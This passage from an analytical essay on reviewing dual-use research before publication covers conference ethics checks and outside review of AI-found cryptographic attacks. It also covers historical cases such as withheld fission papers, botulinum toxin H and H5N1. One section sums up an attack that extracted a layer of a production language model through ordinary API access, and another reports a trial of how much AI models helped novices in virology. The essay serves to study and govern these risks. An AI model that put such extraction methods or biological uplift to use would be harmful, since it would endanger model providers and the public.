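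On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. The order required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, by early September 2025. In the meantime, it suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Sharma and colleagues were still using the 2024 policy's categories as the US framework in May 2026. Researchers with a US grant in December 2026 should ask their funding agency in writing which terms apply to the grant, because the order can stop work that the 2024 policy would have allowed under an agreed plan.

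The European Union's main rule, by contrast, is the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which requires a licence to export certain goods and technologies. Sending a file to someone outside the EU can count as an export. The list includes some technologies related to dangerous pathogens, nuclear equipment and tools for breaking into computers. Information already in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt, but authors and officials can disagree about what counts as basic, as they did in the Netherlands over the H5N1 bird flu papers.

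An EU author may therefore need to consider the law before emailing a manuscript to an American journal. The regulation applies to each export and doesn't require an annual review of the project or a plan for communicating its results. A researcher who shares a file in March and a more detailed one in October has to consider the law both times, but nobody has to check in between whether a new AI model has made the March file more dangerous.

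At the National Academies workshop, Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative described the Bio Funders Compact, which began in 2024 and encourages governments, foundations and investors to review biosecurity risks before they fund research. Yassif said that these reviews can catch dangerous projects before they start, especially outside the United States. Because the reviews take place before the research, they can't assess its results.

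Most computer scientists fall outside this oversight because the US policy concerns the life sciences. No comparable committee would follow the lock group's work from year to year, so the conference's rules may be the only formal check on such research.

### What the checks have caught

When USENIX made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, which Hantke and colleagues attribute primarily to papers that lacked the section. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes the chairs' totals for the whole year. Of 2,385 submissions, they rejected 350 (14.7%) for breaking the submission rules, which cover length and anonymity as well as ethics. Of these rejections, 245 were in the first cycle and 105 in the second. Together, the two accounts imply that the rate fell to about 9% or lower in the second cycle, perhaps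 because authors had learned what USENIX wanted.

Neither figure shows how many papers the chairs refused because publishing them would have been dangerous. A paper without the section failed even if it was harmless, and a dangerous paper with a well-written section went on to the referees. Two of the junior researchers interviewed admitted to copying ethics text from other papers or having a language model write it. That may be part of why USENIX made the section optional again, though a PC chair told Hantke and colleagues simply that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it".

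More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work, and one recalled thinking about ethics more for USENIX in 2025 than for any other conference. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the sections compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. Their interviewees had all agreed to an hour-long interview about ethics, so they probably care more about it than most researchers.

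Using lists of keywords, Hantke and colleagues found ethics-related content in 22.3% of papers at the four leading security conferences in 2024, before the USENIX requirement. The share was 28.3% at USENIX, 23.0% at IEEE, 20.7% at NDSS and 16.5% at CCS. In the early 2000s, the overall share was close to zero. Authors may have become more careful, or more studies may involve human participants, which has long required authors to write about consent.

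Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 of the same year's papers and found that authors reported ethics inconsistently. Those who discussed ethics concentrated on review board approval, the protection of participants, and disclosure to vendors. Authors seldom discussed how they had balanced a study's harm against its benefits, which is the central question for a dual-use finding.

The team also recorded whether each paper mentioned "responsible disclosure" or "vulnerability disclosure". Many security papers report no new flaw, so the share among all papers would understate how often attack papers describe telling a vendor. A paper can also use either phrase without saying when the vendor was told or whether a repair followed. To measure how well IEEE's rule works, researchers would have to take only the papers that report a flaw in a product people use, and compare the dates when the vendor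 heard of the flaw, the repair came out and the paper appeared.

Rejecting a paper doesn't always keep it from the public. One person told Hantke and colleagues of a paper that one leading conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. Authors can also post the work as a preprint, where readers won't see any warning that the conference attached. Two interviewees largely dismissed this concern, saying that papers in lesser venues have little effect on the field or on a career. That may be true of academic readers, but a burglar could still use a method published in a lesser venue.

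### Whether venues check too early and only once

The security researchers most often complain that ethics committees act too late. A committee that reads a finished paper can't undo the disruption an experiment has already caused to somebody's network. Some junior researchers wanted to consult a committee before starting work. Two senior researchers recalled that such a service had existed but that hardly anyone had used it.

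The same check comes too early to assess the risk of publication. Referees at ACM CCS who read the lock group's paper in May would see how hard the attack was then. They could hardly test it on the newest AI models, since CCS forbids them to upload any part of a manuscript to a public AI service. That rule keeps manuscripts confidential, but it leaves the authors as almost the only people who can find out what a current model can do with their paper.

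Some venues look at a paper more than once. CCS asks some authors for a minor revision, and referees judge the revised paper before accepting or rejecting it. USENIX may ask for more information about ethics at any point in the review, and can make acceptance depend on changes that an assigned referee, called a "shepherd", has to approve. IEEE publishes a summary of up to 500 words with each accepted paper, giving the referees' reasons for accepting it and their remaining concerns. Authors see a draft of the summary, and the shepherd removes any concern they address in the final paper. IEEE also has authors add their ethics section to the final paper, which gives them a good chance to update it.

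So authors can often make a paper safer after acceptance. If the lock group had submitted to the second cycle of CCS 2026, on 29 April, it would have received its acceptance on 17 July. The August model would then have come out several weeks before the final text was due on 13 September. The group could have removed the radio commands, but it would have needed the chairs' agreement because the referees had accepted a paper that contained them.

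But these later checks deal with concerns raised earlier in the review. None of the three calls includes an instruction to reassess a paper when an AI model has come out, a repair has failed or a rival has published. If the August model had come out in October, CCS would already have had the lock group's final text, and the paper would have appeared on 15 November unless the group itself had intervened.

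The period between final text and publication, when no one checks the paper, varies widely. At CCS in 2026 it was 98 days for the first cycle and 63 for the second. At USENIX in 2027 it will be 69 days for second-cycle papers and 209 for first-cycle papers under embargo. IEEE publishes immediately, so it has almost no gap, but its authors have the least time to respond to bad news after acceptance. Attackers' tools can also improve during an embargo, after the last person has checked the paper.

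The withdrawal rules make the problem worse. If the lock group learned something alarming halfway through the review, IEEE would not let it withdraw after it had received its reviews, and CCS would make it wait for the decision. These rules probably exist to stop authors from wasting referees' time by withdrawing whenever the reviews are bad. An exception for new safety information would not undermine that purpose if authors had to show the chairs what had changed.

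A second check would not need another committee. USENIX already verifies the links to authors' code before the final version, and IEEE already collects an ethics section at that stage. Either could use the same form to ask authors whether anyone who couldn't use the finding at submission could use it now, and which AI models they tested to find out. The chairs would then need to read only the papers whose authors answered yes, plus a few of the others to check their answers.

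## Review by outside experts and governments before publication

Before publishing, the door-lock group could also show the manuscript to a radio engineer, a locksmith who knows which buildings use the lock, and a government security agency. They would advise on whether publishing is safe, when to publish and how much detail to include. Conferences don't arrange such advice, and referees mainly judge whether a paper deserves publication.

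### What outside reviewers add and what they risk

Each reviewer may know something the authors don't. A radio engineer might find that an attack on an electronic lock fails through a steel door, which lowers the risk. A locksmith might know that a chain of care homes uses the lock and takes a year to install new software, which raises the risk. Neither reviewer gains a publication from the paper, so they can recommend a delay more easily than the authors can.

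Every extra reader may leak the finding. Reviewers may also lose their independence if the authors choose them, pay them or decide whether they see the next result. A reviewer with no deadline can delay a warning that people need.

Governments can appoint reviewers too, as the United States did when it asked its biosecurity board to review the H5N1 bird flu papers. In cryptography, outside review had mostly been informal. Anthropic consulted HAWK's designers about its results on that scheme, and its next set of results led to a more organised review.

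### Anthropic's lattice papers

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent draft papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November 2026. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These US standards for exchanging secret keys and signing messages were designed to withstand quantum computers. Like HAWK, both use lattices, but companies had already begun to rely on them.

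Several of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes its 21 members, who come from universities and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia and serve in a personal capacity. The group advises on disclosure and on how to tell the people affected.

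Much of what the public knows about the review comes from Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The news site Unchained reported his account, and the details below come from an AI-written summary of that report, Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026). Drake says that Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of EPFL began the initiative to bring together AI companies, academics and NIST, the US standards agency. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results.

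Anthropic first planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November, according to Drake. It moved the date to Friday 27 November because of the Thanksgiving holiday, then to Monday 30 November. Basis Desk gives no reason for the second postponement.

By then, people outside the review had heard that something was coming. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and researchers' claims that they had seen the findings. *Nature* ran a story about a possible breakthrough on 26 November, and *The Guardian* followed two days later. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying he had heard "many, many rumors" that one or both leading laboratories had a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, one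 of the most widely used encryption methods.

Zvi (2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*) thinks much of the early alarm came from people misreading Aaronson. Aaronson had predicted that the laboratories were almost certainly holding back important results, and that some of their algorithms would break systems in use.

CIRG's launch made the speculation worse. On 29 November Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's new website, which listed a "forthcoming" statement. He then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, finds it ironic that people took the existence of a group formed to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

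Anthropic published four papers late on 30 November. One described the quantum attack, and the other three strengthened confidence in "unstructured" lattices, a slower alternative without the regular algebraic patterns that the attack uses. The same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reported that the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks on the same standards, and that even those older attacks were far from practical.

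CIRG also advised companies to continue moving to the new standards. Otherwise, a worried company might have stayed with its older encryption, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The group recommended using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that one scheme can be replaced quickly. This advice could not have come from Anthropic's proofs because, as Knodel points out, a computer-checked proof doesn't establish what a result means for security.

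The review took 14 days, including five days from the two postponements. The delay was short compared with the months a conference takes, and it put nobody at risk because the attack was impractical. The main harm was several days of public alarm about a result that nobody outside the review could check.

### Why the attack is far out of reach

Drake says that as publication approached, Anthropic's estimate of the number of operations the attack would need fell from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1,000. The first number has 3,011 digits and the second has 302.

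Neither is remotely feasible. If every atom in the observable universe (about 10^80) were a computer that had performed 10^20 operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed about 2^391 operations by now. An attacker would do much better to guess the 256-bit key that ML-KEM produces, which takes at most 2^256 tries.

CIRG says that, on assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. It therefore treats 2^1,000 as a lower limit, whereas Drake gives it as the estimate. CIRG's figure is more reliable because it comes directly from the people who did the calculation. Drake's account is the only source for the reported fall from 2^10,000.

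An attack this slow is still an advance because of how its cost grows. The lattices in these standards consist of *k* blocks of size *n*. Leaving out smaller factors, CIRG gives the attack's running time as *n* raised to the power of log *n* times a polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed, the running time is at most about:

*n*^(*c* × log *n*)

Here *c* is a constant that depends on *k*. Suppose that *c* is 16, that logarithms are to base 2, and that an older attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps. These values are invented, but they show the pattern:

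| Block size *n* | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |

The new attack is faster only when the blocks are very large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks, so the last row never applies to them.

In this example, a fall from 2^10,000 to 2^1,000 at a block size of 256 means *c* has dropped from about 156 to about 16. Reducing it to 2 would make the new attack as fast as the older one. Nobody knows whether such an improvement is possible, but CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future and says the key question is whether that will make systems in use easier to break. Its assessment covers the attack as of 30 November, so somebody needs to repeat the calculation whenever the attack improves.

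CIRG's members used AI models to help optimise the attack before estimating its cost. Other reviewers should do the same, because readers with similar models will try to improve an attack as soon as they have the paper.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

CIRG could vouch only for the results it had assessed. On the evening of 30 November, Pearl concluded that the lattice papers explained the rumours, but two days later the US government revealed that there was something else.

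Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US officials announced on 2 December that they had learned from AI companies of weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement, the NSA (the US agency for codebreaking and for protecting classified networks), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Separately, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call.

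The two messages can both be right, although many readers thought they conflicted. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, wrote that the government saw no immediate threat but that its own NSA disagreed, and Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported similar puzzlement. According to the NSA's advisory, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A military plan that must stay secret for 30 years therefore needs protection long before anyone can break the encryption, while a shopper whose bank card expires in three years faces much less risk.

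Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 2 December that the American advisory reinforced its own timetable for the change. The next day its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, was separate from the lattice papers, and posed no immediate threat, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

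On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

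So within a week Anthropic had published one set of findings in full and withheld another:

| | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Unnamed cryptography in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Who could use the attack | Nobody | Not criminals, in Whitehouse's view |
| What users should do | Continue adopting the standards | Move to post-quantum standards sooner |
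| What the public got | Full papers and an outside assessment | A warning without methods or names |

Publishing the lattice papers gave attackers nothing they could use and let other researchers check the attack and study how far it might improve. Users may need years to fix the withheld weaknesses, and a published method could help attackers throughout that time.

### Whether users can act on a warning without details

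The best reason for secrecy here is that users, such as banks, can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works. The advice is to move to the post-quantum standards, whichever algorithm is weak. Knodel, writing about the lattice rumours, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting until experts have assessed a finding.

The benefit of secrecy depends on how long it lasts. Two companies separately made discoveries of this kind in recent months but have not said whether they found the same weakness. They also note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months in this kind of mathematics, as they do in hacking, anyone might be able to repeat the work by August 2027, counting from December.

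Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Secrecy is therefore much more likely to protect organisations that move in 2027 than those that wait for the British deadline.

That makes it important for people to believe the warning and act on it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes how little information they had. NIST had issued one statement, late on 3 December, that named no algorithms. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they speak.

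Johnson (2026) adds in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Meanwhile, people online have speculated that banks might be vulnerable within days or weeks.

The general warning also omits details that an organisation needs to decide what to repair first. Suppose a hospital can replace either the encryption on its patient records or the digital signatures on its software updates this year, but not both. If the weakness affects encryption, the hospital should protect the records first, because thieves could copy them today and read them later. If it affects signatures, a thief could forge an update once he has a working attack, but records he has already copied would stay secret.

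The agencies could reveal more without publishing the method. They could name the affected algorithms, say whether an attack needs a quantum computer, or give a date after which nobody should rely on the old systems. A date would help defenders most for the least risk, because it wouldn't show attackers where to look. Naming an algorithm would help the hospital decide what to repair, but it would also show anyone with thousands of AI agents where to search. A proof without the method, like the one for Google's quantum circuits, would carry the same risk.

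Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details, but that people should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Most organisations already planned to replace both because of quantum computers, so the advice was useful and probably revealed little. If the weakness turns out to affect only one of them, he will have narrowed the search without revealing which one.

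### Goldwasser's argument

Some people responded to the discoveries by calling for limits on AI research into cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, disagrees in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure of discoveries, especially when defenders need time to assess and repair a weakness, but opposes slowing the research that produces them. She argues that cryptography has become strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories.

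Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement to defend testing what their models can do. Her argument supports this testing, because a company that stops looking for weaknesses will not find one in time to warn anyone. It gives less support to keeping methods secret for years. If others will soon make the same discoveries, the secret won't last, and in the meantime independent cryptographers cannot check the companies' claims or look for related weaknesses.

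Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Pearl quotes the cryptographer Chris Peikert as saying that a common form of this encryption uses the same kind of structured lattice as ML-KEM. Goldwasser therefore has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, although her argument about research doesn't depend on which schemes remain secure.

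### How many people to tell

Drake blames the November rumours on accidental leaks from a review circle that was too large. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of accidentally leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five reviewers and 33% with twenty.

Extra reviewers find fewer and fewer new mistakes. If each has an even chance of noticing a particular error, five reviewers will catch it 97% of the time, so fifteen more can add very little. But reviewers have different expertise, and the sixth may be the only one who knows how banks use the affected system. It is better to show the full method to a few specialists and give the people who run affected systems only what they need to fix them. In the lock example, the radio engineer would see the attack code, while the care homes would learn only that an important update is coming and when to install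 it.

### Which channels to use

Basis Desk reports that Drake also criticized the reviewers for using Slack, an office chat service, instead of a messenger such as Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the participants' devices can decrypt them. On Slack, someone who breaks into one member's account might be able to read the whole discussion.

The leaks that *The Information* described involved people hinting in public at what they knew, which encryption would not have stopped. Reviewers therefore also need to agree on what they may say, including whether they may admit to being reviewers. They should prepare a short public statement before they start, so that they can correct a false rumour without revealing the finding.

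It would also help to set up the group before there is anything to review. If CIRG had launched in the spring and regularly published assessments of ordinary papers, its website would have attracted little attention in November. Drake says the organisers plan a second version of the group, ideally as an independent non-profit.

### Who chooses the reviewers

If authors choose all the reviewers, they may pick people who usually agree with them. Outsiders had little information for judging CIRG's independence. Its members served in a personal capacity, but the first public notice came from an Anthropic employee. Otto found that the group's website did not explain how it chose incidents, how it would publish findings or whether it had any formal authority. None of this shows that its assessment was biased. The group advised NIST to standardise schemes based on other designs as well, so it was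 not simply defending the current standards.

A company can also influence the outcome by choosing what reviewers see. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. Failed attacks can be as informative as successful ones, because a scheme that a strong model has tried and failed to break for a month deserves more confidence than an untested one.

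The lock group could choose one reviewer and ask a coordination centre such as CERT to choose another. The lock maker should comment on how long a repair will take, but it should not be the only judge, because it would benefit from keeping the flaw quiet. All reviewers should declare who pays them and whether they expect further work from anyone involved.

### When reviewers disagree

Giving every reviewer a veto makes unnecessary delays more likely. If each of five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless paper, there is a 41% chance that at least one will object. But if the authors can ignore every objection, the review may have no effect.

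Reviewers should first write down their views separately, so that the most senior or most worried person does not sway the others. Anyone who objects should identify the passage or file that causes the problem, who could misuse it, and what would make it safe to publish. For example, a reviewer of a paper on a flaw in wireless locks could ask the researchers to withhold the radio commands until 80% of the locks have new software. An objection that the паper is simply "too dangerous" gives them no condition to meet and could delay publication indefinitely.

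The group also needs to decide in advance what happens if the disagreement continues. For an ordinary software flaw, it could publish on an agreed date unless a named person outside the project accepts a specific reason to wait. If a mistake would be very serious and irreversible, the group should by default withhold the dangerous part and review it again on a fixed date. In either case, publishing the objections with the paper would help readers judge the decision.

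### When a state wants to keep the finding

A government that learns of a weakness may want to use it. The NSA has to protect American systems, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and a weakness in widely used encryption could help it do so. Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work, but outsiders seldom learn how the agencies decided a particular case.

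Whitehouse said that exploiting the December discovery would remain "the domain of national security", which suggests that states are the most likely to exploit it. There is no public evidence that the US government is doing so. The government has urged people to replace the affected cryptography, which would gradually make the weakness less useful for spying. But the government could still benefit in the meantime, particularly by spying on countries that are slow to replace the cryptography.

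Researchers can limit this conflict of interest by making sure someone responsible for the repair knows at least as early as the intelligence agency. They can also agree on a date for the next decision and keep the right to publish if the repair stalls. Telling several governments would reduce their dependence on one, but it would create more chances for a leak, and each government might want to use the weakness too.

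Suppose researchers find a flaw in a lock, and the police ask them to keep it quiet so that officers can use it to search suspects' flats. The lock maker can still repair the lock if the researchers have already sent it the full report. If they went to the police first, the police could ask them to delay the report, which would leave tenants exposed to any burglar who finds the same flaw.

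## Findings whose danger changed before publication

This section covers six cases, from physics, biology, computer security and AI, in which somebody reassessed a finished finding before it was published. By then, two of the findings had become riskier to rely on or publish, two had become safer, and people disagreed about the danger of the other two. In one of the cases, American physicists began withholding their papers on nuclear fission in 1940. No government had asked them to, and the officials they approached left the decision to them.

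### Turner's paper on uranium-238

By late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had finished a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction by itself. Turner pointed out that inside a nuclear reactor uranium-238 would gradually turn into a new element, later named plutonium, and predicted that atoms of this element would split readily. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it.

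The danger of Turner's paper depended on whether anybody could build a reactor, and that was becoming more likely. The same spring, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, which made it suitable for the core of a reactor. Their result and Turner's made each other more dangerous, because theirs showed how to make a reactor work and his showed that a reactor could make material for a bomb. The war was also going badly, and by June German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army.

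The physicist Leo Szilard made the second judgement. A year earlier he had tried to stop physicists in several countries from publishing on fission, but a team in Paris published anyway. Turner sent Szilard a copy of the new paper, and Szilard persuaded him to ask *Physical Review* to delay it. Szilard was already holding back a paper of his own on reactors. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested that he do the same with the carbon result, but Fermi kept the result secret after a senior colleague asked him to.

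These agreements covered only people Szilard knew. On 15 June *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner had predicted but had not seen its relevance to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a voluntary system. Journal editors sent fission papers to Breit's committee, which circulated them by post among specialists, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Within weeks the system covered all American research on fission. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

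Turner's paper appeared only after the war. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how *Physical Review* decided to release 18 papers that authors had withheld. On 5 March 1946 the journal's editor, John Tate, told the president of the American Physical Society that he was sending them for publication, and gave him a chance to object. The president agreed but suggested consulting Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's work on declassification. Tate thought the short papers contained nothing that the government's own report on the project hadn't already indicated. By the time he wrote to Tolman on 29 March, he also thought it was a little late to stop them. Tolman advised him to consult the project's current declassification chief, in a reply that arrived on 8 April. Many of the papers came out in that month's issue, so Tolman's advice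 may have had no effect.

Withholding Turner's paper still looks right, although it may have achieved less than Weart suggests. He thinks the paper could have given German scientists an essential clue, but they could read the Berkeley letter, and in July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route to a bomb material. Keeping the carbon result secret probably mattered more. Later that year German scientists concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, which they might have recognized as a mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure. They turned instead to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it.

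The best-known authors still received credit for work they published late. Glenn Seaborg and McMillan submitted their work on plutonium in 1941, published it in 1946 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1951. Szilard worried more about physicists who were not yet well known, and suggested paying them extra for withholding their papers.

### The trial of AI help for 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions. The only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use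 the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off. The participants practised with a harmless virus.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

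By the time Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the trial ended, all three companies had released stronger models. The participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The researchers also mention newer AI systems designed for biology, which make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. That matters because the models' wrong sequences and wrong choices of material had held participants back on one of the core tasks.

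*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, gives more cause for concern about what novices can do at a computer. It reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although access made no clear difference on one long written virology test. The two results are compatible because someone can learn the right answer from a model and still contaminate the cells during an experiment.

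An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. Two of the funders each had a representative on the board. One of them, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies, whose members had an interest in a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main measure before participants started, and the people who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI, so the funders had little opportunity to influence the outcome.

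For a reader in February 2026, the trial answered some questions about risk and left others open:

| Question | Answer from the trial |
|---|---|
| Did mid-2025 models let most novices do this work? | No. About one in twenty finished |
| Did they help at all? | Probably a little, mainly with the earlier steps |
| Could they have doubled a novice's odds of finishing? | Possibly. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting that |
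| Would the newest models help more? | Not tested |
| Could a novice obtain the materials and set up a laboratory? | Not tested |

The third answer is uncertain because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, in which the likely effect of AI on a typical task was a 1.4-fold improvement and anything above 2.6-fold was improbable. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

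Publishing was the right decision. Nobody had run a larger trial of this kind, and the paper contained little that a malicious reader could use. Its title gives the date of the models, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst risk from the best AI. Readers who repeat only that AI "does not help novices" leave out both the date and the warning. The researchers could have updated the result with little extra work by asking the newest models the participants' saved questions shortly before publication. This would have shown whether the models still gave the wrong answers that had stopped novices in 2025, though not whether novices could now finish.

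### The botulinum toxin called type H

In 2013 researchers in California reported a new botulinum toxin, made by bacteria from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Scientists sort them into seven types, A to G, according to which antitoxin (a medicine containing antibodies) neutralises them. The new toxin seemed to resist every antitoxin, including one that the US Army had made against all seven types, so the researchers called it type H. Antitoxin is the only drug treatment that makes the disease milder and shorter (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016, *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*). The researchers therefore described the toxin but withheld its gene sequence, which could have helped someone make a poison that no drug could treat effectively.

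The toxin then turned out to be less unusual than it had seemed. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field, comparing its gene with known ones showed it was a hybrid of types F and A, and a second team found that existing antitoxins could neutralise it. Scientists renamed it FA. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reports that the bacteria also make a type B toxin, which complicated the testing. A mixture of antitoxins against A and B neutralised both toxins.

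These results largely removed the case for secrecy, which had depended on the lack of a treatment, and the sequence became public. In 2016, Pellett and colleagues, including scientists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, published a detailed study of the purified toxin.

Withholding the sequence seems to have been right, even though the alarm was exaggerated. The researchers who found the toxin could still release the sequence later, and doctors learned of the toxin straight away. But other scientists needed the sequence to see that the toxin was a hybrid. Anyone who withholds data because of an alarming claim should therefore share the data in confidence with a second laboratory as soon as possible, so that it can check the claim.

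Some danger remained because neutralising the new toxin takes from 20 to more than 500 times as much antitoxin as neutralising the standard toxins, depending on the antitoxin. Existing antitoxin works in a laboratory, but a hospital also needs to know whether it has enough.

### The attack that recovered part of a language model

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its internal workings secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a customer could recover part of them through ordinary use of the service. For less than $20, they extracted one complete layer from each of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They estimated that extracting the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model, would cost less than $2,000.

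Almost any competitor could have afforded the attack, so its cost was no safeguard. The risk fell because the researchers told the affected companies about it before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make it harder. The paper appeared in March 2024 with the full method and a discussion of defences.

This was the easiest of the six decisions. The companies ran the models on their own computers, so customers had nothing to install. The harm was also limited, since one layer is a small part of a model and nobody could have rebuilt GPT-3.5 Turbo from it. Publication let other companies check whether their own services had the same weakness.

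### The H5N1 bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams finished experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Each team produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to estimate how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both teams, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers.

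The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. Board members wrote the next month that they had been unanimous and found the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude". According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal power over the papers, but the journals held them back. On 20 January 2012 flu researchers, including both teams, agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days.

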